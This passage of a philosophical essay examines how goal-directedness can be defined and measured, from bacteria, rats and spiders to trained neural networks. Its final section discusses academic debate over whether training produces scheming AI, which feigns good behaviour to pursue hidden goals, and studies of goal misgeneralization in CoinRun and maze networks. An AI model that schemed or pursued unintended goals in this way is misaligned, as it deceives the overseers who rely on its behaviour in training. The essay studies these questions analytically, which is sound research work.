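Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put the search for a definition aside. They took systems that most people agree are goal-directed and measured how persistent and how plastic each one was. Persistence, in their sense, is how much more often something moves towards its goal than chance would predict:

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R)

Here G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the proportion that would be towards the goal if the thing moved at random. P is 1 if every move is towards the goal and 0 if the moves are no better than chance.

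Lee and McShea first used this measure on recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts them rose steadily from one end to the other. A bacterium swims straight, tumbles to face a random direction and swims on. Its runs are longer when the concentration is rising. They checked its position along the channel every half second. In one band of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were towards the higher concentration, or about 52 per cent. Since chance would give 50 per cent, P is about 0.05. It was around 0.04 along most of the channel, so these bacteria climb the gradient by moving up it only slightly more often than down.

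Lee and McShea's second measure compares the length of the path taken to the goal with the starting distance from it. If each extra unit of starting distance adds S units to the path, plasticity is 1/S, and something that heads straight for its goal scores 1. This is closer to efficiency than to Braithwaite's plasticity. Lee and McShea chose this measure because, in one or two dimensions without barriers, even something that wanders at random eventually reaches the goal, so reaching it from several starting points doesn't distinguish goal-directed movement from random wandering.

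For the second system, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, moving one fingertip along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. The source was in a new place in each of the 40 runs. On average, the person began to feel the heat about four units away.

| | Bacteria | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | about 0.04 along most of the channel | 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to 12 units |
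| Plasticity | 0.714 and 0.502, for two finishing lines | 0.176 |

The person scored higher for persistence and the bacteria for plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They warn against using the figures to rank people and bacteria, because the tasks differed so much. The person spent much of the long path searching for any warmth at all. The grid also lowers the score, because the finger needs at least 7 steps to reach a source 3 units across and 4 units up, though the straight-line distance is only 5 units.

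The bacterial plasticity scores are probably too high. Lee and McShea could count only the bacteria that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them. They thought using median path lengths would limit the effect, but the missing paths are likely to be the long ones, especially for bacteria that started far away.

These measures require an answer to Scheffler's question, since, as Lee and McShea acknowledge, one has to know where the goal is. They chose the two finishing lines in the channel arbitrarily. Presumably no bacterium was trying to reach either line, yet both lines gave respectable scores, because a bacterium that climbs the gradient crosses every line on its way. Persistence can't distinguish between these possible goals either, since a move towards one point further up the channel is also a move towards all the points beyond it.

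The experiment does separate two other candidates for the end, the chemical signal and food. The bacteria swam towards a chemical that *E. coli* can't digest, so they track the signal, although responding to such signals presumably spread among their ancestors because it often led to food. On Bedau's view, climbing this particular gradient did them no good.

### Candidates that never come apart

Each of these replies works best when someone can produce one result without the other. Some candidate ends always occur together in practice, and then it matters why.

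In the least troublesome cases, the possible ends could be separated, but nobody has ever separated them. Suppose a rat has always found its food in the same corner and dies before anyone moves the food. We can no longer use Powers's test to find out whether the rat was heading for the food or for the corner, but there may still be a fact about where it would have gone if the food had been moved. Wright's condition and Bedau's both favour the food without any further experiment, because the rat learned its route by finding food there and benefited from eating it. This answer can conflict with the result a test would have given. If the rat was running out of habit, it would have gone to the empty corner and stayed there, so the test would have identified the corner as its end.

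Other candidates can't be separated without changing the laws of nature. Kodaj mentions that food always exerts a tiny gravitational pull on a rat that eats it, and that the rat's heart is always beating at the time. He sets both aside as background conditions, which would hold whatever the rat did. That is true of the heartbeat, but the food's pull grows stronger as the rat runs through the maze towards it. Since reaching the food always increases the pull, no experimenter can disturb the two separately, and Powers's stability factor, which compares variances, can't show which of them the rat is after. The other replies can rule out the pull. Powers also requires that a system sense what it controls, and the rat has no organ that could detect so small a force. Nor did the force play any part in teaching the rat the route, and a stronger pull does it no good.

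None of the replies distinguishes between two descriptions of the same state. Blood that is 90 per cent water is also 10 per cent other substances. Anything that changes one percentage changes the other by the same amount, so their stability factors are identical. They also have the same causes and benefits. This hardly matters for a kidney, because there seems to be no further fact about which percentage it is maintaining.

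With people, there is sometimes a fact about which end they are pursuing. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not want to marry his mother. He could not have done one without the other. Yet a messenger who told him the truth in time could have stopped the wedding by changing what he believed about Jocasta, without changing anything about her.

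## Absent ends and inner representation

Oedipus was mistaken about who Jocasta was, but she existed. The absent-goal difficulty is that a system can also pursue something that does not exist or that it never reaches. Alchemists spent centuries looking for a stone that would turn lead into gold, and a salmon may swim a long way towards a hatching stream that has since dried up. Scheffler's example, which Tugby (2024) discusses at length in *The property of goal-directedness*, is a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. If there is no mouse in the wall, no mouse can guide the cat, and the cat can't catch one.

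### No signal from the mouse

The difficulty is most serious for feedback definitions. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, reaching a goal involved a second object or event, such as the ship a torpedo is aimed at. If there is no mouse, there is no second object, so there is no distance from it and no error to reduce.

They could reply that they required signals from the goal only at *some* time, and that the cat may have heard scratching an hour ago. But if a loose pipe had made the noise, the cat would crouch in the same way, although no mouse had ever sent it a signal.

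A feedback machine can keep pursuing an absent goal if it stores the goal internally. For example, two machines might start at 0 on a track, one steering by the light of a lamp at 10, the other storing the number 10 and reading its own position from marks along the track. Each covers half the remaining distance at every step, so both move to 5 and then to 7.5. If someone then removes the lamp, the light-seeking machine has no error to measure, while the other moves on to 8.75 and keeps approaching 10. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is like the second machine. If the furnace is broken, the house never reaches 20, but the thermostat still measures the error from that setting.

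A defender of feedback can therefore say that the cat, too, compares its situation with something stored inside it. This is reasonable, but it gives up the 1943 essay's rule against looking inside the thing being studied.

Definitions based on a range of conditions need less revision. Braithwaite's collection V(G) contains the conditions under which the cat's behaviour would end in a catch. It includes many in which the hole has a mouse in it, but none in which the hole is empty. Sommerhoff would have to drop his requirement that the actual response and the actual surroundings lead to the result. Both definitions would then depend entirely on what the cat would do in conditions other than the actual ones.

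### If a mouse appeared

The obvious reply to Scheffler is that the cat is waiting for a mouse, even if none ever comes, because it would chase one that came out. Scheffler answered that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream placed within reach, so by the same reasoning drinking cream would also be the goal of its crouching.

The cream shows only that the cat likes cream, not why it is crouching at this spot. A better test is to plug the hole with cement while the cat watches. The cat should sooner or later leave, whereas it should stay if someone takes all the cream out of the house. The crouching then depends on signs of mice, not of cream, which is a good reason to say that the cat is waiting for a mouse. But because there is no mouse to move, this test works by changing what the cat has reason to expect, so an observer who relies on it is already treating the behaviour as dependent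 on some state of the cat.

Tugby raises a further problem for any definition based on what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. Suppose the cat's owner would put down some salmon just as a mouse came out. The cat would turn to the salmon and ignore the mouse, even though it is waiting for a mouse now. One can try to exclude such cases by requiring that the cat's relevant inner properties stay the same until it has had time to make the catch. But the definition can still fail because of something outside the animal. A bird of prey, for example, might be confused by its prey's shadows and so always wound the prey without killing it. The definition would then imply that the bird's goal is to wound.

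The natural remedy, adding "unless something interferes", fails because nobody could list everything that might interfere with a cat. If interference instead means anything that prevents the catch, the definition becomes a tautology.

Tugby points out that philosophers have met the same difficulty with much simpler properties. A wire might be defined as live if current would flow through anything that touched it. But if a device cut the power at the instant of contact, no current would flow, even though the wire was live until then. Some philosophers conclude that such properties are real features of things that explain what would happen in various conditions, and are not just facts about what would happen. Tugby suggests treating goal-directedness in the same way.

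These cases matter little on the evidence reading, because what the cat would do if a mouse appeared is still good evidence about its purpose, just as getting a shock from a wire is good evidence that it is live. They do count against the definition reading, because a definition has to be right about unusual cases too. They also leave open what it is about the cat that gives it this purpose, whereas an electrician can explain what makes a wire live.

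### Desires, analogies and programs

In his 1950 rejoinder to Rosenblueth and Wiener, Taylor argued that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something in the future and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. Neither has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

This explains how a cat can be waiting for a mouse at an empty hole. The cat wants a mouse and believes there is one in the wall. The belief is false and the desire goes unsatisfied, but both exist while the cat waits. This also explains why the cat isn't waiting for cream, since it doesn't believe that crouching at a mousehole brings cream.

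The belief and desire must also produce the behaviour in the right way. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose. Philosophers have found it hard to define "the right way" without mentioning purpose again.

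Nagel complained that accounts like Taylor's cover too little, since they leave out kidneys and embryos. As Okasha describes it, Woodfield's answer was that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, but we extend it to processes that arise from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel replied that perhaps something in a tadpole's genes stands for the adult frog, but he saw no useful sense in which that resembles a desire. Okasha agrees, but adds that Woodfield may still be right that people speak of goals here because they think of the tadpole as a little like a person.

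Mayr proposed that tadpoles and cats literally have evolved programs. He mainly meant instructions in DNA, though he allowed for "open" programs that learning can modify. Since the program exists before the process starts, nothing in the future has to cause it, and a salmon can follow its program back to the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up.

Nagel objected that the knee jerk also follows a program, yet nobody thinks the leg has a goal. More recently, Okasha has objected that it is misleading to describe the genome as a fixed set of instructions that starts and directs the process, because genes switch on and off in response to their surroundings. Mayr also thought that a program contains the goal simply by containing instructions, but the instructions "turn left, then left again" don't refer to the food at the end of the maze. The machine that only replays stored moves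 also has a program in this sense, but nothing in it refers to 10.

### Okasha's argument for an inner mechanism

Okasha thinks the failure of Mayr's program matters a great deal, because something like it would have to succeed for goal-directedness to be a natural kind. A natural kind is a class whose members belong together because of how the world is, as samples of gold do, and not because people find it convenient to group them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

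1. The processes that philosophers call goal-directed include the growth of a tadpole, the control of body temperature, the migration of salmon and the writing of an article.
2. Outwardly, they have in common only an endpoint that they reach reliably in spite of disturbances.
3. The explanations of how they reach it are quite different, and understanding one of them teaches us nothing about the others.
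4. Outward behaviour also fails to settle which end a process has, and it can't account for ends that are absent.
5. So if these processes form a natural kind, they must share some inner mechanism.
6. The best candidate is an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring the process about.

He concludes that if no such state exists, or if it is found in the wrong class of things, we should stop regarding goal-directedness as a kind.

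He also observes that plasticity and persistence describe human behavior poorly. Someone may start learning the piano, miss a few lessons and take up tennis. We say that for a month this person had the goal of learning the piano, though they showed very little persistence.

The third step is too strong, since Wiener's knowledge of machines that overshoot led him to ask about purpose tremor in patients. Okasha could accept this and still keep his conclusion, because Wiener applied a mechanism from the machines to the patients, delayed or excessive correction, and not merely a resemblance in where they end up.

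Okasha's proposal is a form of goal realism, the view that a goal is a distinct inner cause of behaviour. Braithwaite and Nagel were goal reductionists, who held that talk of goals only summarises patterns of behaviour. For Okasha, the representation need not be conscious. The stored number in the machine on the line, which the machine compares with its present position, would be a simple case. He admits the idea is harder to apply to growth, because biologists disagree about whether genes represent anything. Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally have inner representations.

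### Fields, stances and projections

McShea and his colleague Gunnar Babcock look for guidance outside the thing being guided, which in the torpedo example was the surrounding sound field. Their approach works best with lures. *Teleology*, an encyclopedia article by the philosopher Morton Beckner, mentions the male moth, which finds a female by the substance she gives off. If someone puts the substance on a surface coated with insecticide, the moth homes in on it and dies. No female is present, but the moth is in a field of scent that can turn it back wherever it strays within the field. We can therefore explain the moth's behaviour without assuming that it has an inner picture of a female.

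The cat is a harder case, since the smell of mice may have faded from the hole long ago. In *Machine Wanting* (2013), McShea suggested that when someone acts on a want, the want is a large field of activity in the brain that surrounds the mechanism producing the movements. The field is then outside the mechanism but inside the animal. This may be why McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, question whether one has to choose between internal and external accounts. A critic who favours representation can answer that the field is largely representation under another name, because the field in the waiting cat has to differ from the one it would have if it were waiting for cream, even when neither mouse nor cream is there.

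Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer another way to explain goals without an inner picture of the end. They treat goals as temporary attractors, states that a system tends to move towards and settle in, within the loop of sensing and moving that connects an animal with its surroundings. The cat's crouching is then one pattern in that loop, and its goal is the state the pattern tends towards. This works well for a cat that usually catches something, but it is less clear what the pattern tends towards in a house that has never had mice.

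The American philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by crediting it with beliefs and desires. He thinks that if "it thinks there's a mouse in there" lets us predict when a cat will stay at a hole and when it will leave, there is no further question of whether the cat *really* believes this or wants the mouse. An empty hole is no problem for his view, because the description can be useful whether or not the mouse exists.

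This may seem too generous, because one can describe a thermostat in the same way. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposes that we should explain behavior by goals only where no single mechanism explains it. A thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and that mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so we don't need to say that it has the goal of keeping the room close to 68. A cat that wants a mouse may crouch by the hole, try the other side of the wall, come back after supper and prick up its ears at a squeak, and its goal explains all of these together. Oddly, Bennett's limit implies that if neurologists found a single mechanism behind all this behavior, the cat would lose its goal without changing in any way.

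Okasha takes seriously the more sceptical possibility that people project goals onto nature. Psychologists have found that even young children see intentions where there are none. Perhaps a growing tadpole and a firefly's mating display seem alike only because both remind us of someone trying to do something. The ethologist David McFarland went further and held that even human purposes are an illusion that natural selection has built into us.

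Our tendency to see too many goals is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that there are none. James began with an onlooker who mistakes magnetism for love, and a card over the magnet was enough to correct the mistake. Projection can't fully explain why we attribute goals if some attributions pass such tests and others fail. It may still explain the tadpole's case, where the attributions that pass may have nothing else in common.

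### Markers that can mislead

Several of these views try to explain how an end can guide behaviour. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mistakes in action* that an end usually doesn't have to guide behaviour, even when it is present. Actions start and stop in response to markers, which are physical things that indicate the condition for acting or for stopping.

They apply this to blood clotting. Clotting is needed when a vessel is cut, but the platelets that begin the clot have no receptor for cuts. A cut exposes them to collagen, a protein they don't normally touch, and their receptors respond to a sequence of three amino acids that recurs along it. The sequence is a good marker only because platelets are reliably exposed to it when a vessel is damaged. Any equally reliable marker would have worked as well. Animals can also learn new markers, as when a previously meaningless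 sound comes to indicate food.

The marker and the thing it marks are separate, so one can occur without the other. A clot may form inside an artery that isn't bleeding, or fail to form in a wound. Hill and colleagues count these as mistakes, and they argue that mimicry depends on the same separation. The moth on the insecticide has made this kind of mistake, and perhaps the cat has too, if the scratching of a loose pipe keeps it there. Absent goals need no special explanation, since any system that responds to signs should be expected to pursue them sometimes.

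Hill and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether platelets have a goal. They start from the assumption that organisms have survival goals, such as feeding and avoiding predators. We can call a clot in the wrong place a mistake only if we already know what clotting is for. They can therefore explain why the platelets went wrong, but not how one would discover from the platelets alone that the end was to stop blood loss.

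Their treatment of nests is less cautious. A bird has to finish its nest before any chicks can test it, so they argue that the bird must work to an internal standard of what a nest should be. Yet they also cite research on whether birds build by a few simple rules, each responding to the state of the nest so far, and warn philosophers not to decide such questions in advance. A bird that adds a twig wherever it feels a gap could produce a good nest without any standard for the whole.

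### When an inner state represents an end

Whether the bird has a standard or only rules depends on what counts as representing an end. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, makes this question more precise by asking when a directive state, one that shapes what a system does, is a representation and when it is only a trigger. Philosophers have mostly studied states that carry information about the world, rather than directive states.

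A trigger reliably brings about one behaviour. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, it makes a muscle contract, but Ward sees no reason to say that the cell represents the command to contract. Likewise, the heart sends oxygen round the body without representing an instruction to deliver it.

On her view, a directive state is a representation only if it can help bring about the same outcome through different behaviours when conditions differ. She defends this condition on the grounds that speaking of representations helps us explain how a system achieves one outcome under varying conditions, which a trigger doesn't explain.

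Ward's criterion applies James's fixed end and varying means to what one identifiable state inside the animal causes. In principle, a physiologist could find that state in the cat, change it, and see whether the crouching, the listening and the chasing all change together. A pattern of behaviour with no such state behind it would not meet the criterion. Without this requirement, her account might look circular, because Okasha wanted representation to supply what varied means could not, and Ward uses varied means to define directive representation.

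By this criterion, many supposed representations are only triggers, and Ward says that we should attribute content to directive states much more sparingly. The platelet's receptor looks like a trigger, and so does the bird's response to a gap if all the bird ever does is add a twig. The number 10 stored in the machine on the line looks more like a representation, because it leads the machine to move right from 0 and left from 30, though whether those are two behaviours or one is a matter of judgment.

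Ward's criterion is for what makes something a representation, not for what gives it its content, a distinction she takes from the philosopher William Ramsey. A state in the cat that passes her test might represent a mouse, food, or anything small that runs. The hole is empty, so there is no mouse to help decide between these, and an experimenter needs some way to change how much the end matters to the animal without changing anything else.

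### Rats that have gone off their food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, psychologists at Cambridge, found such a way in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet, sugar and mixed diet. Each rat earned one kind by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what it did.

Next, with no lever available, they let the rats eat one kind of pellet and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the rats came to dislike that kind. For some rats this was the kind they had earned, and for others the free kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but delivered no pellets. The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free ones.

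Because the lever no longer produced pellets, the rats had no chance to learn that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Had it still produced them, the nasty taste would have followed each press and could have weakened the habit directly, as Hull's theory would predict. Both groups had also been ill equally often and had come to dislike one of the foods from the same box, so neither sickness nor a general dislike of the box explains the difference. The groups differed in whether the spoilt food was the one that pressing used to bring.

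The test also addresses the absent-goal difficulty directly. The box contains no pellet that could send the rat a signal, but the rat's behaviour depends on what it has learned about a particular kind of pellet.

In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams found that rats pressed a lever less after devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500. The heavily trained rats kept working for food they had learned to avoid. Okasha reports that Dickinson calls such behaviour habitual, because a goal-directed action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. But 500 presses is not a general threshold, since rats that Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla (1988) trained to perform two actions for two different foods remained sensitive even after extended training.

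A test of varied means could easily miss this difference. Both of Adams's groups had learned to press from the results of pressing, so both were docile in Perry's sense, and if one paw were blocked, a rat from either group might well use the other. Devaluation instead changes the value of the end while leaving the means unchanged.

A follower of Hull could still object that the sight of the lever reminds the rat of the sickening food, so the rat keeps away from the lever. Dickinson and colleagues (1996) answered this with a single pole that rats could push to the left for one food and to the right for another. After one food was devalued, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Since the pole was the same in both cases, an aversion to the pole can't explain why they pushed less in one direction. A follower of Hull could stretch the theory to fit this result by giving each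 push its own internal stimulus, specific to one food and sensitive to how much the rat now likes it. But that stimulus would then do most of what Okasha wants a representation of the end to do.

A rat may represent less than one would expect of a person. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson (1991) made rats ill after a single training session. Rats that had no further contact with the food before the test pressed the lever as much as healthy ones. They pressed less only if they had tasted the food again before the test, as though they had to discover their disgust before it could affect what they did, whereas a person who got food poisoning at a restaurant would not usually need to eat there again before avoiding it.

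Dickinson adds a second requirement, that the animal be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward. If food that used to follow one action begins to follow another, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha thinks this requirement is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to work out new connections between actions and rewards. He suggests that behaviour is goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other kind of explanation is feasible, and he concedes that this is vague. His criterion also makes whether behaviour counts as goal-directed depend on how good we are at thinking of other explanations.

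### Portia's detours

*Portia* is a genus of small jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. A *Portia* that sees prey it can't reach directly may look around for several minutes, climb down, lose sight of the prey, and approach it by a long detour. Like James's frog, it has to move away from its goal to reach it, and it does so even when the goal is out of view.

Okasha, following the psychologist Louise Barrett, cautions that this spider's scanning only looks like planning. On his account, the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, which determines where it moves at each moment and happens to bring it to the prey.

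The rule comes from experiments that Michael Tarsitano and Richard Andrew reported in *Scanning and Route Selection in the Jumping Spider Portia labiata* (1999). A spider could see a lure and two routes towards it, one with an impassable gap. At first it looked at both routes, but by the end it looked mostly at the complete one, which it usually chose. Two rules seemed to account for this. The spider kept turning the same way while its gaze followed a horizontal feature away from the lure, and it turned back towards the lure when that feature ended. A gap therefore sends the gaze back early, so the spider ends up looking longest at the complete route.

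Tarsitano and Andrew's rules elegantly explain how the spider looks around before it sets off. They don't steer it once it has climbed down and can no longer see the lure, so the choice it made while looking has to last in some form. The simplicity of the rules also doesn't show that there is no planning, since an accountant who draws up a budget follows simple rules too, line by line.

Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson focus more on the walk itself in *The Execution of Planned Detours by Spider-Eating Predators* (2016). They tested 15 species, including several of *Portia*. Each spider began on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, one containing prey. The tower stood on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid, and a roundabout walkway led from the platform to each box. After leaving the tower, the spider couldn't see the prey, and it sometimes had to pass the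 wrong walkway to reach the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one.

A rule that bases each step on what the spider can see at that moment doesn't explain this, because the prey was out of sight when the spider chose its walkway. The spider must have kept something from its time on the tower, but "take the walkway on the far side" would be enough, and that is closer to one of Ward's triggers than to a representation of prey.

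A later experiment by Cross and Jackson suggests that the spider retains more than a direction. In *Representation of Different Exact Numbers of Prey by a Spider-Eating Predator* (2017), *Portia africana* saw a number of prey, took a detour that hid the prey from view, and then saw the scene again. In some trials, the researchers changed the number of prey during the detour. The spiders behaved differently when one had become two or two had become three than when the number stayed the same. They showed no significant reaction to a change between three and four, or between three and six.

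So a spider on a detour remembers something about the prey at the other end, which we wouldn't expect if it were only following a rule about horizontal lines. Okasha is too confident in concluding that no planning is going on. But a memory of how many prey there were is information about the world, and the experiment doesn't show that this memory keeps the spider walking. To find out, one would have to do as Adams and Dickinson did with the rat, making the prey worthless to the spider while the prey is out of sight and seeing whether the spider turns back.

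## Which end a trained network pursues

Experimenters can test an artificial neural network much more freely than a spider. They can move or remove its target and run the same network through thousands of altered scenes. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as a picture of a maze, into an output, such as a step to the left. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the network for certain results, and training changes the weights slightly so that the actions that earned reward become more likely. After millions of steps the network may score very well, but the score depends only on what the network does in training. Two networks that act alike in every training scene get the same score, even if they would act differently in other scenes. A high score therefore doesn't show which end a network pursues, or whether it pursues one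 at all.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope named two views of this question in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were attacking an argument about scheming, in which an AI feigns good behaviour to serve its own goals. The AI safety writer Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument in a report. According to this argument, a network that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well during training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

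Belrose and Pope answered with a parody. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, so a vast number of functions get all 992 right and nearly all the others wrong. If a network were likely to learn whichever kind of function is most numerous, it would learn one of these, but in practice it learns to add.

One could still try to save the argument by counting goals instead of behaviours, on the grounds that goals explain behaviour. This requires goals to be inner causes, as goal realism holds. In the version that Belrose and Pope attack, a network has an all-purpose engine for achieving goals and a slot that holds the current one. The machine on the line that stored the number 10 was built this way, since replacing 10 with 30 would send it somewhere else. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network has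 only learned many rules of thumb that different situations trigger. Belrose later explained that this part of the essay was a fallback for readers who still thought some form of counting was legitimate.

They argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot, because an engine that could serve any goal would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its task. They also argue that even an explicit inner objective may not match what the whole system does. In a hospital, for example, a language model might propose plans for operations while a second program picks the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough proposals, the second program might choose a plan in which the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits. This is evidence against a goal that controls everything,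 but the second program's score is still a distinct inner cause of which plan is chosen. James claimed only that much for the idea of an end, which "co-operates" with the conditions.

Belrose and Pope's most general argument is that a system's goal can't change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than the goal. But turning a thermostat's dial also always changes what the thermostat would do at some temperature, and the dial's position still explains what the thermostat does.

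Defenders of counting arguments think the parody misses their point. Carlsmith replied that the version he favours starts from uncertainty about which goals training tends to produce, and that this uncertainty is itself a reason to worry. Steven Byrnes, in a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that the count should give more weight to goals that are simpler to specify. A count weighted this way doesn't predict that networks will fail to add, since addition is simpler than a list of exceptions. It may still predict unintended goals, because helpfulness is one of very many goals that are about equally easy to specify. Another commenter asked what the counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights.

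The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compared it to an old puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on the method used to pick the chord. Similarly, the share of possible goals that are harmless depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A critic replied that this share is small under almost any division, and the post's author answered that this is another counting argument. Counting alone cannot settle the matter, because the answer depends on which goals training tends to produce, which experiments can investigate.

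### The frog's flies and the network's coin

Belrose and Pope also blame goal realism for a puzzle that troubled the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog that snaps at small black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies, because most of the black dots around it are flies. Natural selection therefore can't favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no perfectly precise aim for selection to determine. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for networks.

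This is a reasonable answer for a frog that never leaves its pond, but flicking black pellets at it may reveal something that its life in the pond did not settle. A reductionist can accept the result as easily as a realist. The multiple-goals difficulty, which Scheffler had raised about rats and cats, thus applies to trained networks too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same ways of acting are best for both in every training situation. It proves that such training may produce a system that pursues the unintended objective in other situations, but it does not establish how often this happens.

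The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game that Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is for reaching the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels of the game CoinRun. The layout varied, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The networks generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding enemies and obstacles as competently as before. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, because the networks kept their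 skills but used them for an end that their trainers had not intended.

In training, the network did well by James's criterion because it reached the same end in many different layouts, changing its movements to suit each one. But the coin and the wall were together at the end of every route, so varying the layouts didn't help determine which of them the network was pursuing.

In Wright's sense of "because", the network runs right because running right led to reward in the past, and the reward came from the coin. The coin therefore has a good claim to be the end, even while the network runs past it. A test that separates reaching the coin from reaching the far right, as Powers's test separated results, favours the far right as the end. Wright's plankton are a similar case, in which the history of the behaviour points to a different end from the present behaviour.

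### Working out the odds

We can calculate how much evidence each kind of level provides about the network's end. Suppose that end is either the coin or the wall, and that the network reaches it 95 per cent of the time. In an altered level, the network goes to the other place the remaining 5 per cent of the time.

| What happens | Chance if the end is the coin | Chance if the end is the wall | Wall ÷ coin |
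|---|---|---|---|
| Original level: it reaches both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Altered level: it runs past the coin to the wall | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |
| Altered level: it takes the coin | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1/19 |

We combine the evidence from several levels by multiplying the numbers in the last column. An original level contributes 1, so even 100,000 of them leave the product unchanged. If the network runs past the coin in nine of ten altered levels and takes it in the other, the product is 19⁹ ÷ 19 = 19⁸, or about 17 billion. Someone who had thought the coin a million times more likely than the wall to be the network's end would now favour the wall by about 17,000 to 1.

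Real levels are less informative, because a network on its way to the wall can bump into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its standard network got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

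Suppose a network heading for the wall takes the coin by accident in 55 per cent of altered levels. Taking the coin now favours the coin hypothesis by a factor of only 0.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.7, and running past it favours the wall by 0.45 ÷ 0.05, or 9. The same ten results give odds of about 224 million to 1 for the wall, instead of 17 billion to 1. A better test would put the coin where the character has to leave its route to get it.

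The calculation also compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. A network that keeps going right would run past the coin just as often as one that heads for the wall, so the figure of 17 billion doesn't distinguish between those two hypotheses. Langosco and colleagues tested them by making the wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times and went through every time.

So the "far wall" was wrong too, and "keep going right" may not describe an end in the ordinary sense, since it doesn't specify a place or condition where the movement would finish. To help show whether getting further right is an end or only a habit, researchers could test the character on a stretch of level that it can pass only by first going left, a detour like the way out of James's jar.

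Langosco and colleagues used a similar calculation to test whether a path shows any goal at all. On a 20-by-20 grid, they compared how well each path fits a collection of goal-seekers, each with a different target, and how well it fits "devices" that respond in a set way to whatever is in front of them. A path straight to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-seeker. For a path that wanders at random until it reaches a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. However, simple rules generated these paths, not trained networks. They add that the method soon becomes unworkable in complex environments, where it is also hard to decide which goals to include.

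### Variety of the right kind

If two ends always coincide in training, one remedy is to separate them there. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the network ran past it much less often in the tests. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that a small separation can be enough. A network trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

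A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay used the 2 per cent result against simple counting arguments. The network learned the intended end even though countless peculiar ones would also have fitted the altered training levels, which is good evidence that training favours simple ends. But the simplest end to learn may be the wrong one, as going right apparently was in the original experiment. Byrnes replied that CoinRun networks are far too limited to scheme, so their behaviour is little evidence about systems that could.

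### Networks with more than one end

The maze networks from the same study are harder to describe. Their trainers put cheese in or near the top right corner of every training maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a network whose cheese had always been in the top right 5-by-5 area. They used about 5,000 new mazes in which it had to choose between heading for the cheese and heading for the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them.

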